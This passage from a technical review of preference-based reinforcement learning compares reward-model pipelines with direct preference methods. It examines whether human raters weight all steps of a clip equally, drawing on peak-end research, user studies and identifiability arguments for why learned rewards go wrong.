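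CPL does worse when clips come from policies of different skill. In Taranovic and colleagues' tests with four such policies and 500 labels, it succeeded 67.6% of the time, less often than both Preference Transformer and an equal-weight model with IQL. With 50 labels, it succeeded 42.9% of the time, while imitating the recordings and ignoring the labels succeeded 46.2% of the time. Cho and colleagues found a larger gap between CPL and the two-step pipeline on mixed data.

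### Replacing the reward with a description of the behaviour

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single number per step can carry too little information, especially when the right judgment depends on what happened earlier. It also points out that the aim is to produce the behaviour people like most, and that a policy trained on a faulty reward may exploit the reward's errors.

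The OPPO method summarises each recorded trajectory as a vector $z$. A policy learns to reproduce the trajectory given $z$ and the current state. The method also learns a target vector $z^*$ from the preferences by moving it closer to the vectors of preferred trajectories than to those of rejected ones. At test time, the policy receives $z^*$ as its description of what to do. A vector can distinguish a fast run from a careful one even if both would earn the same total reward.

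The bottleneck argument is stronger against rewards that depend only on the current state and action than against rewards in general. Kim and colleagues taught a robot double backflips with a history-dependent reward, and Early and colleagues' construction can turn any rule that scores whole clips into step rewards. Such rewards lose information only if people's preferences don't follow any single score, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, OPPO's target vector might not help much either, because closeness to $z^*$ also ranks all trajectories on one scale.

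### Updating the policy from whole clips

Taranovic and colleagues' PAWS still fits a value for every step, but it uses only each clip's total, because the totals are all that the labels constrain. PAWS fits advantages with an equal-weight sum, as in the regret formula, and then chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{\sigma} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(\sigma)}{\beta}\right) \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

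where $A(\sigma)$ is the total advantage of clip $\sigma$. This is imitation in which better clips count more. With $\beta = 1$, a clip with an advantage of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as a clip with an advantage of 0, and so does every action in it, including any mistakes. Taranovic and colleagues set $\beta$ so that about a tenth of the clips had a real influence on the policy in the robot-arm tasks.

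With 500 labels, PAWS's success rate on these tasks was about 5 points higher than Preference Transformer's, but with 50 labels the two were within 2 points. Another test supports the explanation based on totals. The researchers fitted one model to 64-step clips, then calculated the totals over shorter and shorter pieces when training the policy. Success fell from 78% with 64-step pieces to 76% with 32 steps, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. The model was the same each time, so the drop came from using its values at a finer scale than the labels support.

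Assmus and colleagues' SP3O doesn't fit values. It collects several answers about each pair of clips and estimates how much better the first clip is from the share of people who choose it. If 88% choose it, inverting the logistic formula gives a difference of about 2. The algorithm then changes the probability of every action in that clip in proportion to the difference, so here too all the steps get equal credit, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update.

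Because people in Assmus and colleagues' model also estimate what happens after a clip ends, comparisons of short clips can guide the policy over a whole run. Clip length involves a trade-off. If people watch $N$ steps in total, cut into clips of $L$ steps, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\varepsilon$$

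where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in people's estimates of the future. Longer clips reduce the effect of those errors but leave fewer clips to average over. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased as the number of steps watched grew, as the bound suggests.

SP3O needs new answers after every policy update. In the simulated tests, a program gave 50 answers per pair. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, each update had about 900 pairs, so 100 updates took about 4.5 million answers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per robot task, because their reward model could score new behaviour without asking anyone. Assmus and colleagues suggest that a preference model could reduce the number of questions, but acknowledge that it might bring back the problems of a reward model. They compared SP3O only with other methods without a reward model, so their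 results don't show how dropping the model affects the agent.

### Comparisons on other data

DPPO has done poorly in later comparisons. Taranovic and colleagues had no unlabelled dataset to give it, and even with 500 labels it succeeded only 14% of the time on average across their ten tasks, while imitating all the recordings succeeded 57% of the time. An and colleagues designed DPPO to use unlabelled data, so this test is unfair, but it shows how much DPPO depends on that data.

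Yang, Hsu and colleagues did provide unlabelled data, along with 2,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher. A reward-model method called OPRL beat both DPPO and OPPO in all four groups of tasks, 16 tasks in total. For example, the average returns with a four-legged robot were 631 for OPRL, 569 for OPPO and 309 for DPPO. However, OPRL had the advantage of choosing which clips the teacher compared. It may also have benefited from the kind of data used. The recordings came from an exploring agent that wasn't trying to do the tasks, so they contained little good behaviour for methods that imitate preferred clips to copy.

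The ranking of the methods changes when humans provide the labels. On the two pen datasets, DPPO scored about 76, while LiRE, a method that learns a reward model from ranked lists of clips, scored 5 and 14. On a button-pressing task, LiRE succeeded 70% of the time and DPPO 50%. Yang, Hsu and colleagues also dispute An and colleagues' premise that preferences are easier to learn. They write that reward models tend to overfit when labels are scarce, but models of preferences often underfit and predict poorly.

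Their own method uses neither kind of model and beat all the others on most of the 16 tasks. It uses unlabelled recordings to learn where each action tends to lead, then searches for the task description that best fits the preferences. But the derivation of this search starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of learned features, and averages those features over each clip. Under the paper's conditions, the search is equivalent to fitting a simple reward with all steps weighted equally.

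### When a reward model helps

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse the choice between the two approaches mathematically. They compare the two-step pipeline with DPO, the direct method for language models. A model is misspecified, in their terms, if no setting of its parameters gives the right answer. With unlimited data, the result depends on which model has this problem:

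| What is misspecified | Which approach gives the better policy |
|---|---|
| Neither model | Both are optimal |
| Only the policy | The two-step pipeline is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Only the reward model | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Both models | They tie if the two models have equivalent limits; otherwise either can win |

When the policy model is misspecified, the policy that best fits the comparisons may not be the one that earns the most reward. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always close this gap, but if the reward model and the policy model have equivalent limits, DPO with new comparisons can beat the two-step pipeline.

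With limited data, learning a reward model can work better than DPO even if neither the reward model nor the policy is misspecified. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the policy outputs two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. This makes the reward easier to learn than the policy, because the probability of the first token also depends on what is likely to follow, which can involve all the features. With $n$ comparisons, the best estimator for the reward model has an error of roughly $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, these are about $35/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. A more practical estimator for the reward model has an error of roughly $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is smaller than $d/n$ only when $n$ is fairly small. In experiments with a small language model and 1,000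 to 9,000 comparisons, the advantage of learning a reward appeared as the number of comparisons fell.

An and colleagues' argument best fits the case where only the reward model is misspecified, which favours learning directly from preferences. But the policies in their experiments, like the usual reward models, depend only on the current state. When a task depends on history, as a double backflip does, both the policy and the reward model are misspecified, and Shi and colleagues' analysis favours neither approach. Shi and colleagues also treat a whole response as one action and assume that people's choices follow its reward, so their results don't cover mistaken assumptions about how people combine the steps of a clip.

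## Do people judge a clip by only part of it?

An and colleagues begin their case for dropping the reward model by claiming that people may focus on one part of a clip and ignore the rest. This could mean that people sometimes miss a detail or, more strongly, that a few moments decide their choice and most of the clip has no effect. Both versions conflict with the assumption that every step counts equally, but the stronger one would make that assumption wrong far more often. Interviews with people who compared robot videos support the weaker version. The main support for the stronger version comes from research on how people remember pain, which is a very different task from rating an agent's behaviour.

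If one moment decided a viewer's choice, the viewer may still have weighted every step equally, because a single step with an extreme reward can outweigh the rest. The weighting is unequal only if the same kind of event counts for more in one clip than in another, for example because the viewer overlooked it in one of them.

### The research behind the claim

In support, An and colleagues cite a 2000 work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the paper by Kim and colleagues that introduced Preference Transformer. These sources are not independent, because Kim and colleagues rely on the same work by Kahneman when they write that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of people playing Atari games. According to Kim and colleagues, the players took longer to react and moved their eyes more in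 states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

Those players had to decide what to do next, and they may have hesitated in dangerous states because the decision was hard. Someone comparing two recordings doesn't make that kind of decision. Slower reactions in important states also don't show that the players ignored the other states.

Kahneman studied the peak-end rule, which *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) describes as the finding that people later judge an experience disproportionately by its most intense moment and its ending, rather than by its average. In the best-known studies, people recalled pain from holding a hand in cold water or from a colonoscopy. In the cold-water study, most people chose to repeat the longer of two trials, which added a period of milder pain at the end. A related finding, which psychologists call duration neglect, is that the length of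 an experience has little effect on how people remember it.

If people judged clips this way, the standard formula would often mispredict their choices. A simple version of the rule averages the most extreme step and the last one. The table applies it to a walking robot whose strides are worth 1 and whose stumbles are worth −2:

| Clip | Average of all steps | Average of the most extreme step and the last |
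|---|---|---|
| Stride, stride, stumble, stride | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Stride, stride, stride, stumble | 0.25 | −2 |
| Stride, stumble, stumble, stride | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Equal weighting treats the first two clips as equally good, but under the peak-end rule a stumble lowers the score more when it comes at the end. The third clip illustrates duration neglect, because its second stumble lowers the average but doesn't change the peak-end score, as the worst moment is no worse. Duration neglect therefore matters even when all clips are the same length, since it affects how people judge a long bad spell within a clip.

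The rule may not carry over to clips. Patients recalling a colonoscopy are summarising their own experience from memory, while raters watch someone else's behaviour, usually for a few seconds, and can often replay it. A medical procedure also has a real ending, whereas a clip of a walking robot stops wherever the software cut it. Moon and colleagues point out that studies of the rule typically concern a single, distinct experience, and that peaks and ends are harder to define in a continuous recording with many events.

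To rate how excited they were throughout a video game, players often watch a recording of the whole session. Moon and colleagues trained a model to predict where a player's excitement would change sharply, asked players to rate only those parts, and filled in the rest by interpolation. In a test with 25 people, this reduced mental effort without lowering the quality of the ratings. But the researchers used the peak-end rule to design the method and didn't test whether people's overall judgements follow it.

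Even if raters give extra weight to the end of a clip, memory may not be the reason. In the delivery study, Knox and colleagues found that the value of the van's final position influenced people's choices independently of the rewards in the clip. A viewer who remembered every frame would still have reason to care about the last one, because it shows what the agent can do next.

### What people notice and what they miss

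*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) studied how people compare robot videos. Twelve participants, most of whom knew little about robotics, each compared 36 pairs of recordings of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. They then watched a screen recording of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

All of them prioritised either safety or efficiency, and most considered their criteria in order of importance. Some criteria depend on single moments, such as a collision or the can's closest approach to the edge of the table. Others, such as the time taken, the distance travelled and the smoothness of the movement, build up over the whole recording, so someone who attended to only one moment couldn't judge them. The interviews therefore don't fit the strong version of An and colleagues' claim, although people's accounts of their own decisions may be incomplete.

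However, one participant didn't notice a minor collision between the can and the table, and others found small details hard to see in the videos. Several also said they didn't know enough about robots to judge some of the details. This is direct evidence for the mild version, because a collision that viewers don't notice doesn't affect their judgement, even if they would have marked the robot down for a more obvious one.

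Judgements also changed during the session. One participant at first considered it essential that the robot not knock the can over. After seeing the robot knock a can over and still pick it up, he gave collisions a different priority. Because he then judged the same event differently, no fixed per-step reward can fit both his earlier and his later choices. Boredom was also a problem, and one participant called the work "incredibly tedious".

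These recordings showed a complete task, and participants averaged about 26 seconds on each pair. Clips as short as those of Christiano and colleagues contain less to overlook, so the rate of missed details that Lyu and colleagues found may not apply to the most common kind of preference data.

Lyu and colleagues then built an interface to help people notice more. It has buttons that jump to important frames, such as collisions and the moment the robot releases the can, and charts that highlight unusual features of each recording. It starts with pairs that differ clearly, so people can form their criteria, and occasionally repeats a pair to check that their answers are consistent. They tested it with 42 people, who each compared 105 pairs using either this interface or a conventional one.

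People who used the new interface were significantly more consistent and reported noticing more relevant details. They also took significantly longer, but did not find the work significantly more demanding. Because the interface changed several things at once, we can't tell from the test how much of the improvement came from the important frames. The results do suggest that people miss some details because of how the clips are shown, rather than because of a fixed way of judging them.

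### Asking people for their reasons

Asking people is a more direct way to find out which moments mattered to them. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) had people recruited online compare videos of a simulated robot moving past three pedestrians to a goal. One group of 20 people gave only preferences, while another group of 20 could also explain in writing why they preferred a video. Each person compared 20 pairs. The second group gave reasons for 61% of the pairs in which they had a preference, or about 210 pairs.

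The published examples of the reasons people gave for their preferences mostly describe the clip as a whole. One person preferred a video "because of the fast speed", which is a quality of the entire clip. Another wrote "Did not hit a human", which would be false if a collision happened at any point. These reasons don't suggest that people ignored most of the video, though a few examples can't show what was typical.

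Holk and colleagues turned the reasons into highlights, which are short stretches of the preferred clip that the reward model should treat as especially good or bad. The procedure has three steps:

1. The language model GPT-4 reads the reason and identifies which of three features it refers to: speed, distance to people or distance to the goal. It also decides whether the person meant the feature as praise or criticism, and whether its value was high or low.
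2. A program searches the clip for the stretch, of a length fixed in advance, where that feature was highest or lowest.
3. Extra terms in the loss are meant to raise the rewards in positive highlights and lower them in negative ones. The standard formula, with its unweighted sum, still predicts the preference.

A program chose the highlights and their length was fixed, so they can't show how much of a clip people used to judge it. They may not even match the moments people had in mind. For example, GPT-4 interpreted "Did not hit a human" as praise for a large distance to people, so the program would highlight the stretch where the robot was farthest from everyone, even though the person who wrote the comment may well have been thinking of a near miss.

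The highlights nevertheless seem to have improved the reward. The robot trained with them reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on preferences alone. In simulations where a program gave both the preferences and the highlights, the method learned faster from 200 comparisons than the standard approach did from 400. Training on the highlights alone worked much worse. In a simulated running task with 200 comparisons, it gave a final reward of 635, compared with 2,378 for training on both.

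These gains could occur even if people don't judge clips by only a few moments. In the running task, the program based its highlights on forward speed, which accounts for most of that task's reward, so the highlights gave the reward model a strong hint about what it had to learn. In the experiment with people, the researchers had chosen three features relevant to the task. The reward model may have benefited much more from learning which features mattered, as with the ticked reasons that Nayak and colleagues collected, than from learning when they mattered.

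Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, proposes a method that would answer the question about moments better. People would mark the individual steps that influenced their choice, and the reward model would learn to treat the same steps as important. The model's own view of a step's importance is its sensitivity to that step:

$$\xi_t = \sum_j \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_{t,j}}(x_t+\epsilon_i)\right|$$

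Here $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describe the state and action at step $t$, and each $\epsilon_i$ is a small random disturbance that makes the estimate more stable. The value of $\xi_t$ is high if a slight change to the step would change its reward a lot, and an extra loss term pushes it up for marked steps and down for the others. Sensitivity is an imperfect measure of importance, though. If a robot lying on the ground gets a reward of −10 whatever the exact position of its limbs, $\xi_t$ is close to zero even though the fall may have decided the comparison.

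Karalus tested the method with a program instead of people. The program marked the steps that it estimated had most influenced the output of an already trained policy, so the marks don't show what a viewer would notice. With error-free labels and 700 comparisons, the method's average performance was higher on three simulated robots, but the improvement was conclusive only for the one-legged Hopper. When the program imitated common human errors, the method learned significantly faster in several cases. Both methods eventually reached the same performance.

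The method also penalizes the model for treating many steps as important. Karalus justifies the penalty by stating that most human explanations are sparse, which is close to An and colleagues' claim. The experiments can't confirm Karalus's claim because no people marked any steps.

### When people step in to correct a robot

The moment when a person stops a robot is also evidence of how they judge its behaviour. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections by 120 people who had watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. The paper compares two ideas about how the behaviour looks to a person before they correct it. In one, it looks steadily worse until they step in. In the other, inspired by the peak-end rule, it looks better and better up to a peak and then looks worse.

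Wang and Fitzgerald turned each idea into preferences between neighbouring moments. Under the steady-decline model, each moment before the correction is better than the next one. Under the peak model, the order reverses at a peak whose position the algorithm must estimate. A network learned a value for each moment from these preferences, and a second network used the recent values to predict how soon the person would step in. With the best of three training settings, the predictions were off by an average of 0.94 seconds under the steady-decline model and 1.11 seconds under the peak model. Shuffling the values made the predictions significantly worse for both models, so the way the values changed over time helped predict when the person would step in.

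The result fits people who follow a robot's behaviour continuously and step in when it has drifted too far. It is only indirect evidence about clips, because someone who may have to stop a robot has a good reason to watch it all the time, and a rater may not. The peak model also differs from the peak-end rule, because it describes how the behaviour looks from moment to moment, not how a person sums it up afterwards.

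### How presentation changes the judgement

Bewley and Lecue took the peak-end rule into account when they designed their experiments. They reasoned that watching a video takes time, so people might give too much weight to its most intense moments and to its later parts, which they remember better. A static picture, such as a line plot, would not create this problem. When two videos are shown one after the other, people may also use the first as the standard for judging the second.

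This is why Bewley and Lecue showed their looping videos side by side. Looping also makes the ending stand out less, since the beginning follows immediately and the viewer can stop watching at any point. They hoped for only a partial reduction in the peak-end effect and did not compare looping videos with ones that play once. Looping lets people see the whole clip, but they may still watch only part of it. It also can't stop them from judging a clip by what they expect to happen next, which Bewley and Lecue consider a more fundamental problem.

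Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how much presentation can change people's choices. Participants first learned how many points each event was worth in a delivery game, then compared routes on a map. The researchers tried to steer some groups towards choosing by partial return and others towards choosing by regret. They compared each group with a control group that judged the same kind of routes without the intervention.

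| Intervention | People per group | Choices closer to partial return? | Choices closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

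In the first experiment, the researchers displayed the numbers without telling people to use them. The training was more demanding, because people learned to calculate the score and practised with feedback before judging 50 pairs.

The last experiment changed a few words in the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction. The one asking which path people would prefer to start with significantly moved their choices towards regret, although the researchers had meant to move them towards the change in expected return.

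Most of the interventions also made rewards learned with the matching formula more likely to produce a near-optimal policy. The clearest exception was teaching people to judge by partial return, which made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because the right reward is hard to identify from partial returns, even when people follow the formula.

The way people judge clips can therefore change somewhat, but people already have some tendencies before any training. In the experiment with two games, regret fitted the choices of people with no special training better than partial return fitted the choices of people trained in it. However, each group had only nine or ten people, and the game is much simpler than a video of a robot.

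Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test whether training can make people pay attention to more of a clip. Partial return and regret both weight every step equally, and they didn't measure which steps people looked at. But someone who adds up the points along a route, as people were trained to do, has to consider every move.

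## Is equal weighting what makes learned rewards go wrong?

Assuming equal weights can ruin a learned reward even when the reward model predicts every label correctly. Showing that this is the usual reason learned rewards go wrong is much harder. An and colleagues offer a plot as evidence, but it comes from a model that can weight steps unequally. Learned rewards have also gone badly wrong in experiments where a program produced the labels by adding up per-step rewards with equal weights.

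### A rater who judges by the most extreme step

Suppose that in each step a robot can stand idle (worth 0), run (worth 2) or trip (worth −3). A rater scores each clip by the value of its step furthest from zero, and gives no label when two clips tie. Any clip with a trip then scores −3, a clip with some running and no trips scores 2, and a clip of only idling scores 0.

This rater prefers a clip of pure idling to a clip of $H$ steps in which the robot runs $H-1$ times and trips once. An equal-weight model that keeps idling at 0 and running at 2 can reproduce the choice only if

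$$2(H-1) + r_{\text{trip}} < 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{trip}} < -2(H-1)$$

The trip's reward must be below −6 for clips of 4 steps and below −48 for clips of 25. None of the rater's other choices requires a larger penalty, so a model that meets this condition predicts every label. Testing it on new clips would not reveal the error either. Fixing idling at 0 and running at 2 doesn't cause the problem, because shifting and rescaling the rewards can always give them those values.

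The error can change what the agent does. If each running step has a 10% chance of turning into a trip, the true value of running is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5 per step. With the trip valued at −48, running seems to be worth 1.8 − 4.8 = −3, so the agent stands still. With 4-step clips, the trip is valued at −6 and running still seems to be worth 1.2, so the agent runs. In this example, the agent stands still if clips are 10 steps or longer.

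Random lapses of attention tend to cancel out over many labels, but this rater's habit always pushes the trip's value down. The large penalty comes from comparing idling with a run that has exactly one trip, as about one in five 25-step running clips does. If the recordings contained no idling, a trip worth −3 would fit every label. The fitted penalty also grows with clip length, even though the robot and the rater stay the same, so refitting the model to clips of a different length could expose the problem.

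### What An and colleagues' plot can show

An and colleagues plotted predicted reward against true reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and concluded that the reward model "fails to accurately capture the underlying reward structure". An inability to represent unequal weights can't explain this failure, because the model in the plot is Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues designed to learn such weights. Unequal weighting looks like the explanation because An and colleagues refer to the plot just after suggesting that people may ignore parts of a clip.

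Preference Transformer's design could itself cause a mismatch between learned and true rewards, because the labels don't determine how much of a step's influence comes from its weight and how much from its reward. The reward it predicts for a step also depends on the earlier steps in the clip, while the benchmark reward depends on what the robot is doing now, so two moments with the same true reward can get different predictions.

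The "true" reward in the plot is the benchmark reward, which increases with forward speed and staying upright and decreases with effort. The raters used different criteria. Kim and colleagues, who labelled the Hopper clips themselves, followed written instructions to prefer the robot that moved further with little energy, but to mark down a robot that landed unsteadily even if it had travelled further. A model that learned these raters' criteria exactly would disagree with the benchmark reward wherever the robot landed badly.

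Those instructions can also have the same effect as judging by the most extreme step. If one unsteady landing outweighs any difference in distance, an equal-weight model must give that landing a penalty larger than the total reward for a clip of good hopping. A rater who watched every frame closely and followed the rule would produce the same labels as one who noticed only the landing.

An and colleagues report another failure with Hopper. When they trained Preference Transformer on 200 labels from one dataset, the resulting agent stood still. The agent in the example also stands still, but a shortage of labels or a constant added to every reward can cause the same behaviour.

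### The same models with human and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They trained the same three reward models on human labels and on labels from a scripted teacher, which adds up the benchmark reward with equal weights. If people's unequal weighting harms the equal-weight models, those models should do worse with human labels, and Preference Transformer should not. Each cell of the table gives the score with scripted labels first, then the score with human labels.

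| Reward model | Mazes | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no history | 26 → 20 | 80 → 62 | 77 → 73 |
| Equal weights, with history (LSTM) | 39 → 24 | 86 → 71 | 73 → 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 → 49 | 80 → 84 | 78 → 75 |

The locomotion results fit the prediction well. With scripted labels, the simplest model matches Preference Transformer, and the LSTM beats both. With human labels, both equal-weight models lose about 15 points or more, while Preference Transformer gains 4.

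But the losses come entirely from the two Hopper datasets. On the two datasets of a two-legged robot, the equal-weight models did about as well with human labels as with scripted ones, or better. Hopper scores also vary widely between runs. The largest loss was on hopper-medium-replay, where the simplest model scored 63 with scripted labels and 12 with human ones, the latter with a standard deviation of 30 across eight runs. When Gao, Fang and colleagues refitted that model to the same human labels with their own code, it scored 64, so the loss disappeared. Preference Transformer's gain also comes from one Hopper dataset, where its score rose from 39 to 69, with standard deviations of about 30.

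In the mazes, Preference Transformer beat the simplest model by 29 points with human labels and by 24 points with scripted labels, so most of its lead there can't be due to how people weight steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's use of history gives the agent a more helpful reward, even when the labels don't depend on history.

The two kinds of label also differ in more than weighting. Kim and colleagues found that people and the scripted teacher often disagreed in every task. In one pair of maze clips, the scripted teacher preferred the robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, while the person preferred the other robot. The benchmark reward ignores flips, so the two disagreed about what counts as good behaviour, regardless of how they weighted different moments. The scores in the table measure success at the benchmark task, so a reward model can also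 score lower because it learned what the person wanted.

Unlike this scripted teacher, people may also answer inconsistently. Sets of human labels can differ from one another too. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which presents a platform and datasets for collecting human feedback, reports that the experimental setup and the number of labellers can change the final performance considerably.

An and colleagues' own experiments with scripted labels, which weight every step equally, don't suggest that equal weighting is the problem either. When they trained the policy with IQL, Preference Transformer performed about as well with scripted labels as with human ones. When they used CQL, it did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. If people's unequal weighting were the main obstacle, the scripted labels should have made the task easier.

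Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed a cleaner comparison. They kept the benchmark reward and changed one thing at a time about the program that supplied the labels. One version, the myopic teacher, pays more attention to the end of a clip and scores it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} 0.9^{\,H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The myopic teacher gives later steps more weight, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip would carry about 65% of the total. Another teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another chooses with the randomness that the standard formula predicts. The reward models always assumed equal weights. Lee and colleagues single out the two teachers that can give wrong answers as often leading to poor performance. The myopic teacher is a mild test of equal weighting, though, because any kind of step can fall at the end of a clip, whereas the extreme-step rater always overweights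 the same events.

There is also direct evidence that a method can assume equal weights and still learn well from people. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, use the standard formula but remove the separate reward model. Their method learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and works backwards to the reward that this value implies:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

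The implied rewards go into the usual unweighted sum, and training adjusts $Q$ until the sums predict the labels. An extra term keeps the implied rewards small, because the labels alone would let them grow without limit. On benchmarks with human labels, the method was competitive with transformer-based reward models and varied less between runs. Hejna and Sadigh attribute much of the variation in the two-step pipeline to errors that pass from the reward model to the estimated values and then to the policy. The result shows that equal weighting need not prevent good performance, but it doesn't measure how much equal weighting lowers performance, because the method also changes how the policy learns.

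### Too few labels to choose between rewards

A reward model can go wrong for lack of data even if people weight every step equally. Many ways of dividing a clip's total reward among its steps fit the same labels. Verma and Metcalf point out that without enough labels or some other constraint, the choice among them is arbitrary, and the model's mistakes show up when it scores new behaviour.

The robot with three kinds of step illustrates this. Suppose a rater really does add up the rewards of 0, 2 and −3, and compares clips of four steps:

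1. The rater prefers four running steps to four idle ones, so running must be worth more than idling.
2. The rater prefers four idle steps to two idle steps and two trips, so a trip must be worth less than idling.
3. The rater prefers three running steps and a trip to four idle steps, so a trip can't be more than three times as bad as a running step is good.

After the first two labels, a model could assign 0.1 to running and −10 to a trip. With a 10% chance of tripping, it would then value running at 0.09 − 1 = −0.91 per step, and the agent would stand still. The third label rules this out. Under any values that fit all three labels, running is better than idling, so the agent runs. The labels still don't determine the exact penalty for a trip.

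The third comparison also distinguishes this rater from the extreme-step rater, who would choose the idle clip. Both raters would give the same first two labels, so with only those labels, nobody could tell the raters apart, and the same faulty reward would fit both.

Real tasks have far more kinds of step. Kim and colleagues' simplest reward model for Hopper has about 70,000 parameters, and they fitted it to 500 labels for one dataset and 100 for the other. Each label gives at most one yes-or-no answer. Neural networks tend to give similar states similar rewards, which considerably narrows the possible rewards but doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right one.

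Verma and Metcalf's experiments support this explanation. Their labels came from a scripted teacher, yet guiding how the total reward is divided among steps still improved policies. The standard method had therefore been dividing credit badly even without a rater's uneven attention. Hopper's failure with 200 labels may have a similar cause.

### Limits that remain when people do add up the steps

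Knox and colleagues show that when people judge clips by partial return, even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the best policy.

One problem is that we can't tell from the labels whether a constant has been added to every reward. The constant doesn't matter when all episodes are the same length, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. But when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, the constant can change which policy is best. For example, in a maze where each step has a reward of −1, escaping in 5 steps totals −5 and wandering for 50 steps totals −50. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to 5 and 50, so the agent learns to stay in the maze.

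Adding a constant to every reward can also make a robot stand still. Suppose episodes last up to 1,000 steps, running earns 2 per step and idling earns 0, and each running step has a 1% chance of a fall that ends the episode. A running robot survives for about 100 steps on average and earns about 200, while an idle one earns nothing. If we add 1 to every reward, running earns about 300 and idling earns 1,000. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant like this in the learned rewards is another possible reason why An and colleagues' agent stood still. It may also help explain why Gao, Fang and colleagues found that performance depended so much on how they normalised the learned rewards.

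Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero, which fixes the constant, but not necessarily at the right value. If every step in the maze has a reward of −1, subtracting the mean makes every reward zero, and the agent gains nothing by leaving. The unknown constant is why partial return did so badly in the delivery study until Knox and colleagues added clips in which the game ended early. Partial return failed in the same way with synthetic labels.

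Importance weights don't remove the problem. In Preference Transformer, the weights in each clip add up to 1, so adding a constant to every reward raises every clip's score by that constant and still leaves the comparisons unchanged.

Learning from preferences is also difficult when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0, while a gamble has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble earns 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11 but loses 0.5 on average if it is worth 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case. A rater who compares single outcomes and never makes a mistake prefers a win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to a loss in both cases, so no number of these labels can show whether the agent should gamble.

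Randomness in people's choices can supply the missing information, because how often they choose one outcome over another depends on how strongly they prefer it. If the stakes were 1.1, 0.9 and 1 point, the standard formula would predict that people choose the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Enough comparisons would distinguish the two cases. At the original stakes, the rater would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons in the first case and once in 8,000 in the second, so distinguishing them would take a very large number of comparisons. The scripted teachers in many benchmarks never make mistakes, so their labels lack this information.

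If clips are too short, preferences between them can fail to show which behavior is best, even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one step with a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, but worse if each has −6. A rater who sees only one step at a time prefers a detour step to the one-step exit in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed clip length. Preferences between one-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count.

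Knox and colleagues' regret model has none of these limits, as their identifiability proof implies. The limits come from judging a clip only by the rewards inside it. Changing how much each of those rewards counts would not generally remove the limits.

### Features that happen to accompany success

A reward model can also latch on to something that merely tends to accompany good behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with labels that a program derived from the summed benchmark reward. The labels in their main experiment were free of errors, every step counted equally, and the reward model could observe everything it needed. They used 52,326 comparisons per task, more than a hundred times the 500 labels in the larger of the two Hopper datasets. The reward models predicted preferences between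 new trajectories very well, but the policies were poor:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: a robot arm reaches for a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding: a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching: a robot arm scratches a person's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

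In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the poor policy than for the good one. For Reacher, it was 45 for the poor policy and 3.4 for the good one. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in finding behaviour with a high learned reward, but the reward model was wrong to score that behaviour so highly.

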